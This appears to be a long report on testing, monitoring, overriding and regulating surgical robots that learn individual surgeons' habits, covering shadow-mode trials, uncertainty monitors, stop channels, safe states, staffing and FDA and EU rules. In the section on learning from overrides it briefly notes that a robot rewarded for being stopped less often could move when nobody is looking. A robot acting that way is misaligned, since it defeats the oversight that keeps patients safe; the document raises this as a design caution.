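| It detects faults and unfamiliar situations in time | Staged faults, with delays and false alarms measured | New monitor, or a profile that changes its alarm rate |
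| The team can continue safely if it stops | Rehearsals in which a nurse takes over | New room, team or type of operation |

Most of this evidence still holds when the profile changes. To identify evidence that may not, *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) suggests labelling each item with the versions of everything that went into it, so that software can find test results that rest on an old version. One robot with forty profiles can fairly be described as a family of related software. For such families, *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) presents a method that first finds the part of the argument that developers can reuse after a change, then checks whether the old evidence still supports it.

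AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train before use and do not change afterwards. A robot that learns only between operations fits this description reasonably well, but one that learned during an operation would be using a model that nobody had verified.

### Testing a new profile before use

An acceptance test for each profile can find common dangerous failures with few trials, but it can't show that dangerous failures are rare. If a profile makes a particular mistake in one of every ten situations of a certain kind, 29 tests of that kind have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. Testers could run the profile on recordings of ordinary operations, then on a phantom with staged difficulties such as a bleed, an unusually wide duct or a second surgeon taking over. The rule of three doesn't apply to the staged cases, because they are deliberately harder than ordinary work, but each is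 likely to reveal more than another routine handover.

Simulation allows many more tests. In November 2026, the Johns Hopkins computer scientist Mathias Unberath described asking a humanoid robot to clear away bottles and other objects after an operation. According to Health Data Management, the researchers first tried variations in a digital replica of the room, then ran a selected version on a real robot in a mock operating room. Because the replica is three-dimensional, they can give the robot simulated camera views from different places. The demonstration shows how software can move from the replica to a physical robot, but one task in a mock room can't establish how reliable the robot would be across shifts, rooms and staff.

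Many older replicas of operating rooms were flat or nearly static. *TwinOR* (2025) describes a way to build realistic ones in which people and equipment move. In *ActOR* (2026), researchers gave a humanoid robot a shared representation of the room. In simulation, the robot spent less time exploring and completed more tasks when something disturbed its work. These methods should help test whether a robot avoids people and finds its way around, but they don't simulate a surgeon's personal habits.

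A computer could run 120,000 handovers overnight, 3,000 with each of forty simulated surgeons. But if engineers built a surgeon's profile and the simulated surgeon from the same recordings, both could contain the same mistake. For example, the real surgeon might have used four clips only because the recorded patients had wide ducts. The profile would then expect four clips and the simulated surgeon would ask for four, so the robot would pass the test despite having the surgeon's preference wrong. Engineers should at least build the simulated surgeon from separate operations, chosen to include different anatomy. Even then, 3,000 handovers without a failure would bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

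### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the robot's software makes predictions during real operations, but the arm doesn't act on them and the team doesn't see them. Medical researchers usually call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is useful. It describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-back images from the original dataset, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the silent trial, it scored 0.50 on 523 kidneys and classified every one as obstructed.

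The researchers suspected differences in the patients, who were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney. Giving the model each child's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them raised the score to 0.85. A retrained model then scored 0.91 on 711 new kidneys. A change of camera could harm every surgeon's profile in the same way, and no test on old recordings would reveal it.

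Shadow mode suits a robotic scrub nurse particularly well because the surgeon usually takes the next instrument within seconds, which shows whether the robot's prediction was right. A hospital could also run a surgeon's own profile, a colleague's and the generic model on the same video of every operation to find out how much of any improvement comes from personalization. If about a fifth of predictions are wrong and errors don't cluster much, 20 operations would be enough to estimate the error rate of a surgeon's profile to within about four percentage points. Dangerous failures would still be too rare to measure this way.

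A silent trial can't test the arm or show how a surgeon reacts when the robot holds out the wrong instrument. It may also count the robot's correct choice as an error if the nurse handed over something the surgeon didn't want. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, and its abstract reports that far more measured technical performance than checked the output against what was true in the clinic. These trials have no formal guidelines, which Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning. Hospitals can still use the results in an assurance case. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team first ran its software in shadow mode and used the findings to prepare a formal safety case.

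### Monitoring the robot during an operation

Once the robot acts, it needs monitors that detect when something is wrong. Empleo and colleagues built one from several copies of the suturing policy, each trained separately on the same 100 or so demonstrations. The copies predict similar movements in familiar situations, but their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar ones. The robot should return control to the surgeon if they differ much more than in normal runs.

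The monitor detected a badly placed camera and a phantom that moved after the needle had gone in. It often did not flag a phantom that moved before that, which was reasonable because the demonstrations included many starting positions and the robot could adjust. In one test, the needle fell at step 8, but the monitor detected this only at step 30, probably because the phantom or the robot's own arm hid most of the needle. The researchers displayed the warnings but let the robot continue, so they did not test whether a surgeon could take over in time.

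False alarms could be a nuisance. The researchers set the monitor to flag about 5 percent of familiar situations by mistake. A robotic scrub nurse that made one check per handover would stop needlessly about once per gallbladder removal. Copies can also disagree because there are two good ways to do something, such as reaching around an obstacle on the left or the right. And if the surgeon has an unsafe habit, every copy will have learned it, so they will all agree on the unsafe action.

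A second monitor could detect a profile that doesn't fit the surgeon, but only fast enough to serve as a backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon refuses one in five of the instruments the robot offers when it uses the right profile, and half when it uses somebody else's. If the robot stops offering instruments after three refusals in a row, it will stop after 14 offers on average with the wrong profile, more than halfway through a gallbladder removal. With the right profile, it will stop by mistake about once in 155 offers, or once every seven operations.

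A monitor is more convincing if it is independent of the policy it checks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes vehicle designs in which one channel chooses the action, another checks it, and a third takes over if the check fails. In the operating room, the checking channel would have to be one that doesn't learn from the surgeon.

### Introducing the robot in stages

Kernbach and colleagues' July 2026 proposal for humanoid robots starts with laboratory tests of skills such as grasping and handing over objects. The robot then has to cope with varied conditions in simulation or in less risky places such as homes, and after that in a realistic operating room without a patient. It would work in a hospital only after these steps, first cleaning and preparing rooms between operations (stage 1) and later doing some of the work of circulating and scrub nurses (stage 2). It would advance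 only after meeting safety thresholds set beforehand.

The order is sensible, but the main text gives no values for those thresholds. Kernbach and colleagues cite gains in lower-risk settings, where success at placing objects rose from 32 to 71 percent. That is impressive for a household robot, but a 71 percent success rate is far too low for passing scalpels. Cleaning rooms would provide evidence about falls, collisions and blocked paths, but almost none about handovers and none about adapting to a surgeon. Stage 2 is also too broad. Fetching a packet from a cupboard is much safer than handing over a blade inside the sterile field, so the robot should have to qualify for each separately.

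Wagner and colleagues in Munich suggest using their robot first in simpler, lower-risk phases of an operation, while a human scrub nurse watches and steps in if needed. This would produce evidence from real handovers, but slowly. If the robot handled only the left trocar, where its predictions are best, it would make about four handovers per operation and need 750 operations to reach 3,000 handovers. They also want the system to keep training on new data from surgery. That would probably improve it, but evidence from one version would apply less well to the next unless the hospital introduced updates in batches and tested each batch.

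Stages also reduce how much the hospital has to show at once, but only while the robot stays the same. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that before an aircraft type enters service, regulators can't get enough evidence to predict its whole working life. They need enough for the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next period with more aircraft. In a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, 3,000 clean handovers give a 91 percent chance that the next 300 are clean, a 50 percent chance for the next 3,000, and about a 2 percent chance for the next 120,000.

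A hospital could start with the generic model and add personalisation later, so that every surgeon's operations first add evidence about the same robot. Surgeons could next choose settings such as speed and grip, which engineers can bench-test across the whole permitted range. The robot would then learn each surgeon's order and timing of instruments, with each profile running in shadow mode while the generic model did the handovers. If a profile would have prevented few offers of the wrong instrument, the hospital could keep the generic model for that surgeon and avoid the extra testing.

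## Who should be able to override the robot, and what should happen then?

A robot that has passed all its tests will still sometimes hold out scissors when the surgeon needs another clip, and somebody then has to override it. That can mean four different things:

- *Stop.* The robot ceases to move.
- *Correct.* The robot carries on, but with a different instrument, position or force.
- *Switch to manual.* A person takes over the task until someone gives it back to the robot.
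- *Discard the profile.* The robot keeps working, but as the generic model.

A stop has to work within about a second, while a correction can take a few seconds. Switching to manual control takes as long as a person needs to get into position. A profile change can wait until the gripper is empty, so that the robot doesn't change its behaviour halfway through a handover.

Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024), in *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants*, gave a robot that pulls on tissue for the surgeon separate voice commands for several kinds of override. "Stop" halts all movement, "release" opens the gripper, "pull less" reduces the force and "terminate" puts the robot on standby. If a robot had only one override button, a surgeon who merely disliked the profile would have to give up the robot's help altogether.

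### Voice, pedal, hand or button?

A laparoscopic surgeon usually has an instrument in each hand, so voice and pedals are the obvious ways to override the robot. Voice is slow. Davila and colleagues measured an average of 1.29 seconds between the end of the word "stop" and the robot's response. Voice control also fails fairly often. In *Speech-mediated manipulation of da Vinci surgical system for continuous surgical flow* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2024), 38 people steered an endoscope with spoken commands, and the software missed or misunderstood 12 percent of them. The endoscope kept moving in the chosen direction until the software recognised "Endo stop" or the endoscope reached the edge of its range, so a missed stop command prolonged the unwanted movement.

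Conversational assistants are even less suitable. The one in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) waits for four seconds of silence before it processes a command. That delay is sensible when a surgeon is asking for a scan and may still be mid-sentence, but it is far too long for a stop command.

Davila and colleagues suggest training the speech recognition on the voices of the surgeons who will use it. This would probably help those surgeons, but it could make the robot worse at recognising "stop" when a relief nurse shouts it. The stop word should work equally well for everyone, whatever profile is running.

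A pedal can switch control faster than a surgeon can react. In a pig operation described in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), the surgeon used a pedal to connect and disconnect the hand controls, and all 101 changes took effect within 0.2 seconds. In *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014) asked 47 eye surgeons and medical students, who had no other task, to release a switch when a light came on. They took 318 milliseconds by hand and 329 by foot, a difference too small to matter here. *MiDAS* (2026) cites longer reaction times, 0.4 to 0.9 seconds, for people who react while controlling a robot.

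Pedals are troublesome because the surgeon can't see them. *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems* (Hamza, Baez and colleagues, 2023) lists five studies that compared pedals with voice for moving a camera. Surgeons preferred the pedal in four, but they often looked down to find the right one. In *Ergonomic Status of Laparoscopic Urologic Surgery*, a survey of 241 Chinese urologists, 43.6 percent were dissatisfied with their pedals, partly because they sometimes pressed the wrong one. Some surgical robots have sensors that warn of this mistake, but according to *The risk of footswitch misstep during robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, they can miss a toe that swings sideways while the heel stays still.

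One remedy is to make starting deliberate and stopping easy. The Hugo surgical robot requires a 1.5-second press before the surgeon can switch arms. *Technology description, initial experience and first impression of HUGO™ RAS robot platform* reports that its surgeons disliked this delay at first but came to see it as a useful protection for beginners. A stop pedal should have no such delay. Engineers could also let the robot move only while the surgeon holds a pedal down, so that it stops if the foot slips off, but this might be hard to keep up for a whole operation. In *A Three-limb Teleoperated Robotic System with Foot Control for Flexible Endoscopic Surgery* (2020), six people worked faster steering an endoscope by foot than by hand, but one found it tiring to hold the foot still.

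The Heidelberg camera robot's touch display and hand guidance both require a free hand, but guiding the arm shows the robot exactly where to go, which is hard to describe in words. Wagner and colleagues do not report how long either method takes.

A stop button lets the nurse halt the robot without the surgeon having to use their hands. This is especially useful when the surgeon sits at a console away from the table and, as *The impact of a wireless audio system on communication* explains, has to rely mainly on hearing. Without the button, the nurse would have to shout and make the surgeon understand before the robot could be stopped.

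| Channel | Measured speed | Typical error | Can a surgeon with both hands occupied use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | About 1.3 s after the word ends | Software misses the word (12% of camera commands failed) | Yes |
| Pedal | 0.3 s to react in a quiet test, 0.4–0.9 s during other work, plus up to 0.2 s for the machine | Wrong pedal; no error rate available | Yes |
| Touch display | No figure | Surgeon looks away from the operation | No |
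| Guiding the arm | No figure | Hand changes more than the person intended | No |
| Nurse's button | 0.3 s to react in a quiet test; no figure for the machine | Nurse is looking elsewhere | Not needed, because the nurse presses it |

A sensible combination would be a pedal for the surgeon and a button for the nurse, with voice as a backup for everyone in the room. None of these signals should pass through the model that plans the robot's work, because such a model can be too slow. The planning model in *SurgeCount* (2026), a robot that counts surgical sponges, took 8.85 seconds on average to respond.

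### The safe state depends on the task

A robot that holds a camera can usually just hold still. But if the endoscope is already pressing on tissue, as may have happened in the cadaver experiment with a humanoid, holding still would keep it pressing.

A robot can also fail to hold still when it should. In the pig operation, the surgeon repeatedly disconnected the right-hand control to reposition the hand, and the instrument should have stayed where it was. It moved less than a millimetre in 42 of 46 cases, but between 2.6 and 17.8 millimetres in the other four. The robot also stalled once for 3.7 minutes, with its instrument tips frozen while the console kept sending commands. After a stall, a robot should discard the old commands and realign with the surgeon's hands before it moves, or it could jump.

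If someone stops the robot during a handover, the arm should stop moving and the gripper should stay closed. The gripper should still let go when the surgeon pulls, as the Munich robot's does in normal use. If the stop also switched off the force sensor, the surgeon would have to force the instrument out of the gripper. A gripper that needs electricity to hold on will drop the instrument in a power cut, so a spring or lock should keep it closed, and the nurse needs a way to open it by hand.

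Holding back tissue is the hardest case, because the robot can injure the patient either by letting go or by holding on. Suppose a robot is lifting the gallbladder so that the surgeon can see the duct, and it has learned that this surgeon prefers a firm pull. The grasper is moving at 5 millimetres per second when the tissue starts to tear. The surgeon takes 0.9 seconds to react, and the robot's delays are the same as those measured for other robots.

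| Time | Surgeon uses a pedal | Surgeon uses voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Tissue starts to tear | Tissue starts to tear |
| 0.9 s | Presses the pedal | Begins to say "stop" |
| 1.1 s | Grasper stops after 5.5 mm | Grasper is still moving |
| 1.2 s | Looks at the tear | Finishes the word |
| 2.5 s | Decides what to do next | Grasper stops after about 12 mm |

If the software misses the first "stop" and the surgeon takes half a second to notice, a second "stop" takes effect at about 4.6 seconds, after the robot has moved 23 millimetres.

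The tissue is still taut after any of these stops. If the robot opened its gripper at 1.1 seconds, the gallbladder would fall back over the duct and hide the tear. If it held its position rigidly, the tear could get worse. The robot should probably keep its grip and ease the pull, over perhaps a second, to a low level that the team agreed beforehand. It should let go only after the assistant has taken hold of the gallbladder with another instrument and said so, which might take until the ten-second mark. Easing the pull could also be wrong if the tension is holding a bleeding vessel closed, so the surgeon needs a quick way to cancel it. In the system that Davila and colleagues built, "pull less" took 2.5 seconds to work, nearly twice as long as "stop".

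### Who may stop whom?

Kernbach and colleagues call for a human override and a return to a safe state, but they don't rank the people who might use it. One workable division would be this:

| Person | Stop | Correct or switch to manual | Discard the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrub nurse | Yes | Yes, for handovers and the instrument table | Yes, if it belongs to the wrong person |
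| Anaesthetist | Yes | Asks the surgeon or nurse | No |
| Remote supervisor | Yes | Only when the team asks | Only when the team asks |

The anaesthetist may be the first to notice that the patient is moving or that the robot's arm is leaning on the breathing tube. A remote supervisor can lose the connection, so the team should never depend on that person to stop the robot.

The nurse's right to stop the robot is contentious because the robot may be doing exactly what the surgeon likes. Suppose someone confirms the surgical count by mistake, and the robot brings the closing suture, as this surgeon prefers, while the nurse is still looking for a missing swab. The nurse presses stop, and the surgeon objects.

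The argument for giving nurses and surgeons an equal right to stop the robot is that a needless stop usually wastes a few seconds, whereas a missing one can injure somebody. The nurse can also see the instrument table while the surgeon is watching a screen. A stop button lets nurses act without anyone's agreement. If they have to persuade a senior colleague first, they may not try, or may fail. Ezzat and colleagues noticed that nurses in their experiment often spoke only when the surgeon had spoken first. They also describe a patient whom anaesthetists could not intubate. A nurse brought the kit for an emergency airway, but the anaesthetists dismissed her, and the patient died.

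However, stopping the robot could be dangerous, for example when it is bringing suction to a bleed, and the nurse may not know why the surgeon wants the robot to do something. Conflicting commands from two people can also confuse everyone. Even a nurse who has the formal right to stop the robot may not use that right for fear of a sharp reply.

The first objection is the most serious, but it is mainly a reason to design better safe states and to let the team restart quickly. Everyone at the table should have the same right to stop the robot, but not the same right to restart it. If a nurse stops it, the surgeon could restart it after hearing the reason, but the nurse should have to agree if that reason concerns counts, sharps or sterility. The nurse's stop halts only the robot, and the surgeon can still reach for the suture, so the two of them still have to talk.

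### Should the robot learn from an override?

A correction shows what the robot did wrong and often what the person wanted instead. In work by Wagner and colleagues in Heidelberg, the surgeon took over less often as the robot improved. The team would like to train future versions directly on corrective commands. A second expert would then also no longer need to rate the camera's view throughout each operation.

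As with demonstrations, the robot may mistake something else for a preference. Suppose that in three operations, a surgeon's robot offers scissors after the third clip and is refused. In the first, a vessel was bleeding. In the second, a trainee was operating. The surgeon wanted a fourth clip only in the third. If the robot treats every correction as a demonstration, it will add all three refusals to the surgeon's profile, and two of them will be misleading.

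Researchers have tried several rules for learning from corrections, mostly outside surgery. SurgeCount's developers discard the robot's failed actions and keep only the segment in which an operator steers it back on course. This teaches the robot to recover from its own mistakes, which expert demonstrations rarely cover. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) instead treats the behaviour after an intervention as better than the behaviour before it. This is easier for the person, whose correction only has to be an improvement. But neither rule would teach the robot that the bleeding vessel was the reason for refusing the scissors.

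A robot can also give less weight to corrections that don't fit the features it tracks. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot carrying a mug tracked only the mug's distance from the table. When a person corrected it to keep the mug upright, the standard method made the robot draw false conclusions about distance, and its arm began to oscillate. With the new method, the robot detected that distance explained the correction poorly and learned much less from it, but it didn't learn to keep the mug upright. In surgery, this rule might keep emergency actions from distorting a clinician's profile, but it would also ignore a real habit that the engineers hadn't thought of. It wouldn't catch the trainee's refusal, which looks ordinary.

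Corrections by hand are imprecise. Someone who pulls the arm closer may tilt the instrument without meaning to. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) limits such errors by letting each correction change only one aspect of the robot's behaviour. This worked better in simulations with a clumsy user, but in a simple task with people, the robot was slower to learn the aspect that needed to change. People also often need several pushes to get what they want. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and Canberk (2021) found that users conveyed their aims best when the robot interpreted the pushes together. If a surgeon nudges the camera three times in ten seconds, the robot should probably treat the nudges as one correction.

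The timing of a correction can help show what the person wanted, according to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). But timing also depends on the supervisor's expertise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices steered a mobile robot away from trouble early, while experts waited until it met an obstacle. A robot that treated early corrections as a sign of strong dislike would misread the novices.

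The safest rule would be for the robot to learn nothing during the operation and to record each override with the name of the person who made it. A stop should never change a profile, because it shows that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done instead. Rewarding the robot for being stopped less often would also be unwise, since it could achieve that by moving when nobody is looking. Corrections by the profile's owner could go on a short list for the surgeon to accept or reject afterwards. Engineers should keep the emergency recordings but use them only to train the generic model.

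### Why override weakens with use

As a robot works better, people need to override it less often and become less prepared to do so. European law may require a person to oversee the robot, but that doesn't keep the person alert. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a supervisor who decides when to step in has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. The alternative is for the robot to alert the supervisor when it needs help, which works only if it detects its own failure in time.

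Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a scrub nurse can take over from a robot, or how much skill nurses lose by supervising one. The closest figures come from the eye-tracking experiment by Ezzat and colleagues. Nurses who shared the work with the robot took a median of 5.3 seconds to deliver an instrument, up from 2.2 when they worked alone, while their workload score fell from 39.9 to 24.6 out of 100. Both changes are consistent with the nurses paying less attention, but they may also have been slower because the robot delivered the six standard instruments and left them with more unusual requests. Only five nurses took part, and each session lasted about half an hour, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

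Loss of practice is easier to estimate. A nurse who works on five gallbladder removals a week makes about 120 instrument exchanges. If a robot correctly handles 17 of the 24 in each operation, the nurse is left with 35 a week. If it handles 23, the nurse is left with five, mostly awkward ones. This loss may matter because, in the study of expertise, experts consistently steered the robot away from the point of failure, while novices often sent it on needless detours. Running one operation a week without the robot would give the nurse another 24 or so exchanges, including the easy ones that build speed.

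When someone takes over from a surgical robot, it should stop at once and transfer control only when that person is ready. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a gradual handover for a robot hand used outside surgery. A display helps the operator match the robot's posture, and control then passes to them over two seconds. The operator can also send the robot back to where it was up to five seconds earlier. A surgical robot could retrace its arm's path this way, but it couldn't undo a cut.

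### A standby nurse, or one supervisor for several rooms?

Keeping a nurse on standby, as Wagner and colleagues propose for the Munich robot, is the safest available arrangement, because the nurse is already sterile, knows the operation and can reach the instruments. But this removes most of the staff savings that are a main reason for having the robot, and a nurse who only watches will probably get bored and react slowly. It would be better for the nurse to keep part of the job, such as doing the counts and handling blades and unusual instruments.

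Kernbach and colleagues envisage a future in which nurses supervise humanoids in several rooms, perhaps from a command centre. They compare this to anaesthesia, where one doctor may oversee several operations. But in anaesthesia a trained nurse anaesthetist stays with each patient, and their plan would put the robot in that role. The comparison is therefore little help in judging whether the plan is safe.

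Suppose one person supervises four rooms with robots as good as the Munich system. Each robot needs help with about seven exchanges in a half-hour operation. If each takes 15 seconds, each room takes up about 6 percent of the supervisor's time, and roughly one call in six will come while the supervisor is helping in another room. If the supervisor also needs 30 seconds per call to work out what is happening in the room, more than two in five calls will overlap in this way. These figures assume that calls come at random and that the robots call for help at the right times. If the robots don't, the supervisor has to watch constantly, which according to *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) effectively limits one expert to one robot.

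Bleeding makes the plan harder still, because it calls for the fastest response and the Munich software handled it worst. Three of the ten surgeons who tried the eye-tracking robot said that a human nurse would be better in an emergency. One supervisor might reasonably cover several robots that clean rooms or fetch packets. For handovers inside the sterile field, each room still needs someone who is scrubbed in and has kept up their practice.

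## What do regulators require of a device that adapts to its user?

Regulators authorise a device in a particular form, and the manufacturer usually has to go back to them before making a change that could affect safety. This requirement is hard to apply to a robot that behaves differently for every surgeon, because a new surgeon's profile could count as a user setting, a change that the regulator approved in advance, or a new version of the device. No regulator appears to have decided which applies to a surgical robot.

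A hypothetical robot hands over instruments in gallbladder removals. Surgeons choose its speed and grip, and between operations it learns each surgeon's order and timing. A hospital with forty surgeons that updates their profiles every month produces 480 new profiles a year, and the manufacturer would need an authorisation for each one if it counted as a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 88 days to clear a recent change to a camera-holding robot. At that speed, a surgeon would have two newer profiles waiting by the time the FDA cleared the first.

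| What changes | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon picks a slower arm speed | User setting | The manufacturer tested the whole range before sale |
| The robot relearns one surgeon's order and timing | Planned change if the regulator approved a plan for it, otherwise probably a new version | The change could affect safety |
| A robot authorised to respond to requests starts to anticipate | New version | It does something the regulator has not assessed |
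| The robot starts holding back tissue | New version | It has a new purpose |

Regulators might treat a profile of five numbers, like the one people tuned by choosing between handovers, as a setting and a fine-tuned network as new software, even if the robot behaves identically with either. It would make more sense to ask whether the manufacturer tested the resulting range of behaviour before sale. That is easy to show for arm speed but very hard for every order in which a surgeon might want instruments.

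### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes what a plan for AI software should contain. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional. Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so the speed setting wouldn't belong in one.

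| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | What the handover robot's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes, how often they happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether they differ between devices | Once a month, the robot may relearn one surgeon's instrument order and shift its timing by up to three seconds |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand | Test each profile on ten operations it did not learn from and on staged emergencies, and require no more wrong offers than the generic model makes |
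| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Fewer spoken requests, against the risk of running the wrong profile or copying an unsafe habit |

If a profile failed its test, the manufacturer would record the failure and not install the profile. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers plan how to return a device to an earlier version. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded and go to court to have it seized.

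A plan can include local changes, which differ from one device to another. The FDA's examples are changes for a clinical site or an individual patient, and an appendix question also mentions changes for one "provider", which can mean a clinician or an organisation. So nothing rules out a plan for individual surgeons, but none of the six worked examples is a surgical robot. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, staff urged companies to consult the agency early if they want local or automatic changes.

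Some of the recommendations fit a personal profile badly. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, but a surgeon who works at one hospital has no recordings from anywhere else. There may also be too few operations. A surgeon who removes three gallbladders a week does about 13 a month, so holding back ten of those for testing leaves three for training.

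A manufacturer could instead test its learning method thoroughly on many surgeons at other hospitals, then run a smaller check on each new profile. This seems the most workable approach, but the FDA would have to accept good results for other surgeons as enough evidence about the next one.

A plan also can't cover everything a robot happens to learn. In one of the FDA's examples, the plan for a patient monitor allows retraining to reduce false alarms, but the retrained software can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The original could only detect instability once it had begun. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability. By the same reasoning, a robot cleared to fetch instruments on request would need a new submission before it could start fetching them without being asked.

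At least one robotic camera assistant has an authorised plan. Moon Surgical's Maestro has two arms that hold a laparoscope and other instruments. The surgeon moves the arms by hand or has the camera follow a chosen instrument on the screen. The plan, which the FDA (2025) cleared in June 2025, allows two changes. Moon may retrain the software to recognise familiar types of instrument more accurately and across more brands, and it may add cautery hooks to the types the software recognises. A Moon employee installs each new version, and users receive a release note and a new manual.

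The plan does not let Maestro learn a surgeon's habits, so it is weak evidence that the FDA would accept a plan for personal profiles. Moon also did no usability validation for this submission, arguing that the changes were not "user-facing". A manufacturer could hardly argue that about a surgeon's profile. Intuitive's da Vinci SP, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in December 2025, has no authorised plan.

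### Two overlapping laws in the European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers the safety and performance of the whole robot, and the AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A medical device is high-risk under the AI Act only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A robot that holds back tissue would need this assessment because it works inside the body. A robot that only hands instruments to people might fall into the lowest device class, where manufacturers mostly assess their own products. Kernbach and colleagues write that the AI Act class depends on what a robot is for, and that handling sterile instruments would be high-risk, but the rules seem to allow a robot that passes scalpels to avoid the high-risk duties. That would be odd, and regulators may well classify such a robot differently.

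If the robot is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse what it does, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This supports letting the scrub nurse stop the robot without the surgeon's permission. But the Act sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't define a safe state for a robot holding torn tissue.

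Article 15 requires manufacturers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A robot that always passes a curved instrument tip up, and treats the surgeon's acceptance as evidence of a preference, creates such a loop. The manufacturer could compare each profile with recordings from before the robot arrived, or regularly have the robot wait for requests. However, the Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so a manufacturer that retrains profiles in its own laboratory and sends them out as updates might argue that its robot doesn't, although the feedback loop would be the same.

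The AI Act has an equivalent of the FDA's plans. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't require a new assessment if the manufacturer determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Device law has separate rules on changes, so the manufacturer would still have to tell the outside body about any substantial changes it plans. If a hospital's own engineers substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's plan, the hospital could take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

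These high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says the amendments keep the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

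The rules could change further before 2028. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, by the lawyer Wery (2026), lists the removal of double regulation as part of the political deal behind the amendments. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties should apply to medical devices only through device law. The rules on oversight and feedback loops may therefore take a different form for manufacturers.

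Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The robot would come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain general safety requirements but no specific duty on feedback loops. In 2023, the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five guiding principles for change control plans. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

### What the technical standards leave open

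Manufacturers usually show that they comply with the law by following technical standards. The main standards for this robot do not specifically address personal profiles.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) | Basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment | Robots that only pass instruments to people, which seem to fall outside its scope |
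| IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) | Guidance on describing how much of a task a machine does by itself | What to do if learning changes that share |
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Finding hazards, estimating and reducing risks, and checking them after sale | How much risk is acceptable, and whether each profile needs its own analysis |
| IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) | Finding out how people might misuse a device, and testing its interface with users | When to test an interface that keeps adapting |

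IEC TR 60601-4-1 separates monitoring a situation, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. A robot that waits for the word "scissors" carries out a person's choice, but once it has learned the surgeon's habits and offers scissors unasked, it also makes the choice. The same robot could therefore be more autonomous with one surgeon than with another, and a single description of its autonomy in the manufacturer's file would be wrong for some surgeons.

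Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should first try to design a hazard out, then add protection, and only then rely on warnings. For blades, this order again favours a fixed slot over software checks, and both over a warning in the manual against teaching the robot bad habits.

Usability testing is difficult for a device that adapts to one person, because the tests normally sample a group of users. The FDA's human factors guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct user group, but a personal profile has only one user. A manufacturer could test 15 surgeons, each with their own profile, and 15 nurses who have never seen those profiles. The nurses' test is probably more important, because they are the ones who will be surprised by the robot's behavior.

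### Who controls the recordings?

A recording of how a surgeon works also shows the nurse, the assistant and the patient. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), recordings that identify staff are personal data. Removing names may not make a recording anonymous, since Zhan and Moore suggest that a surgeon's movements can identify the surgeon.

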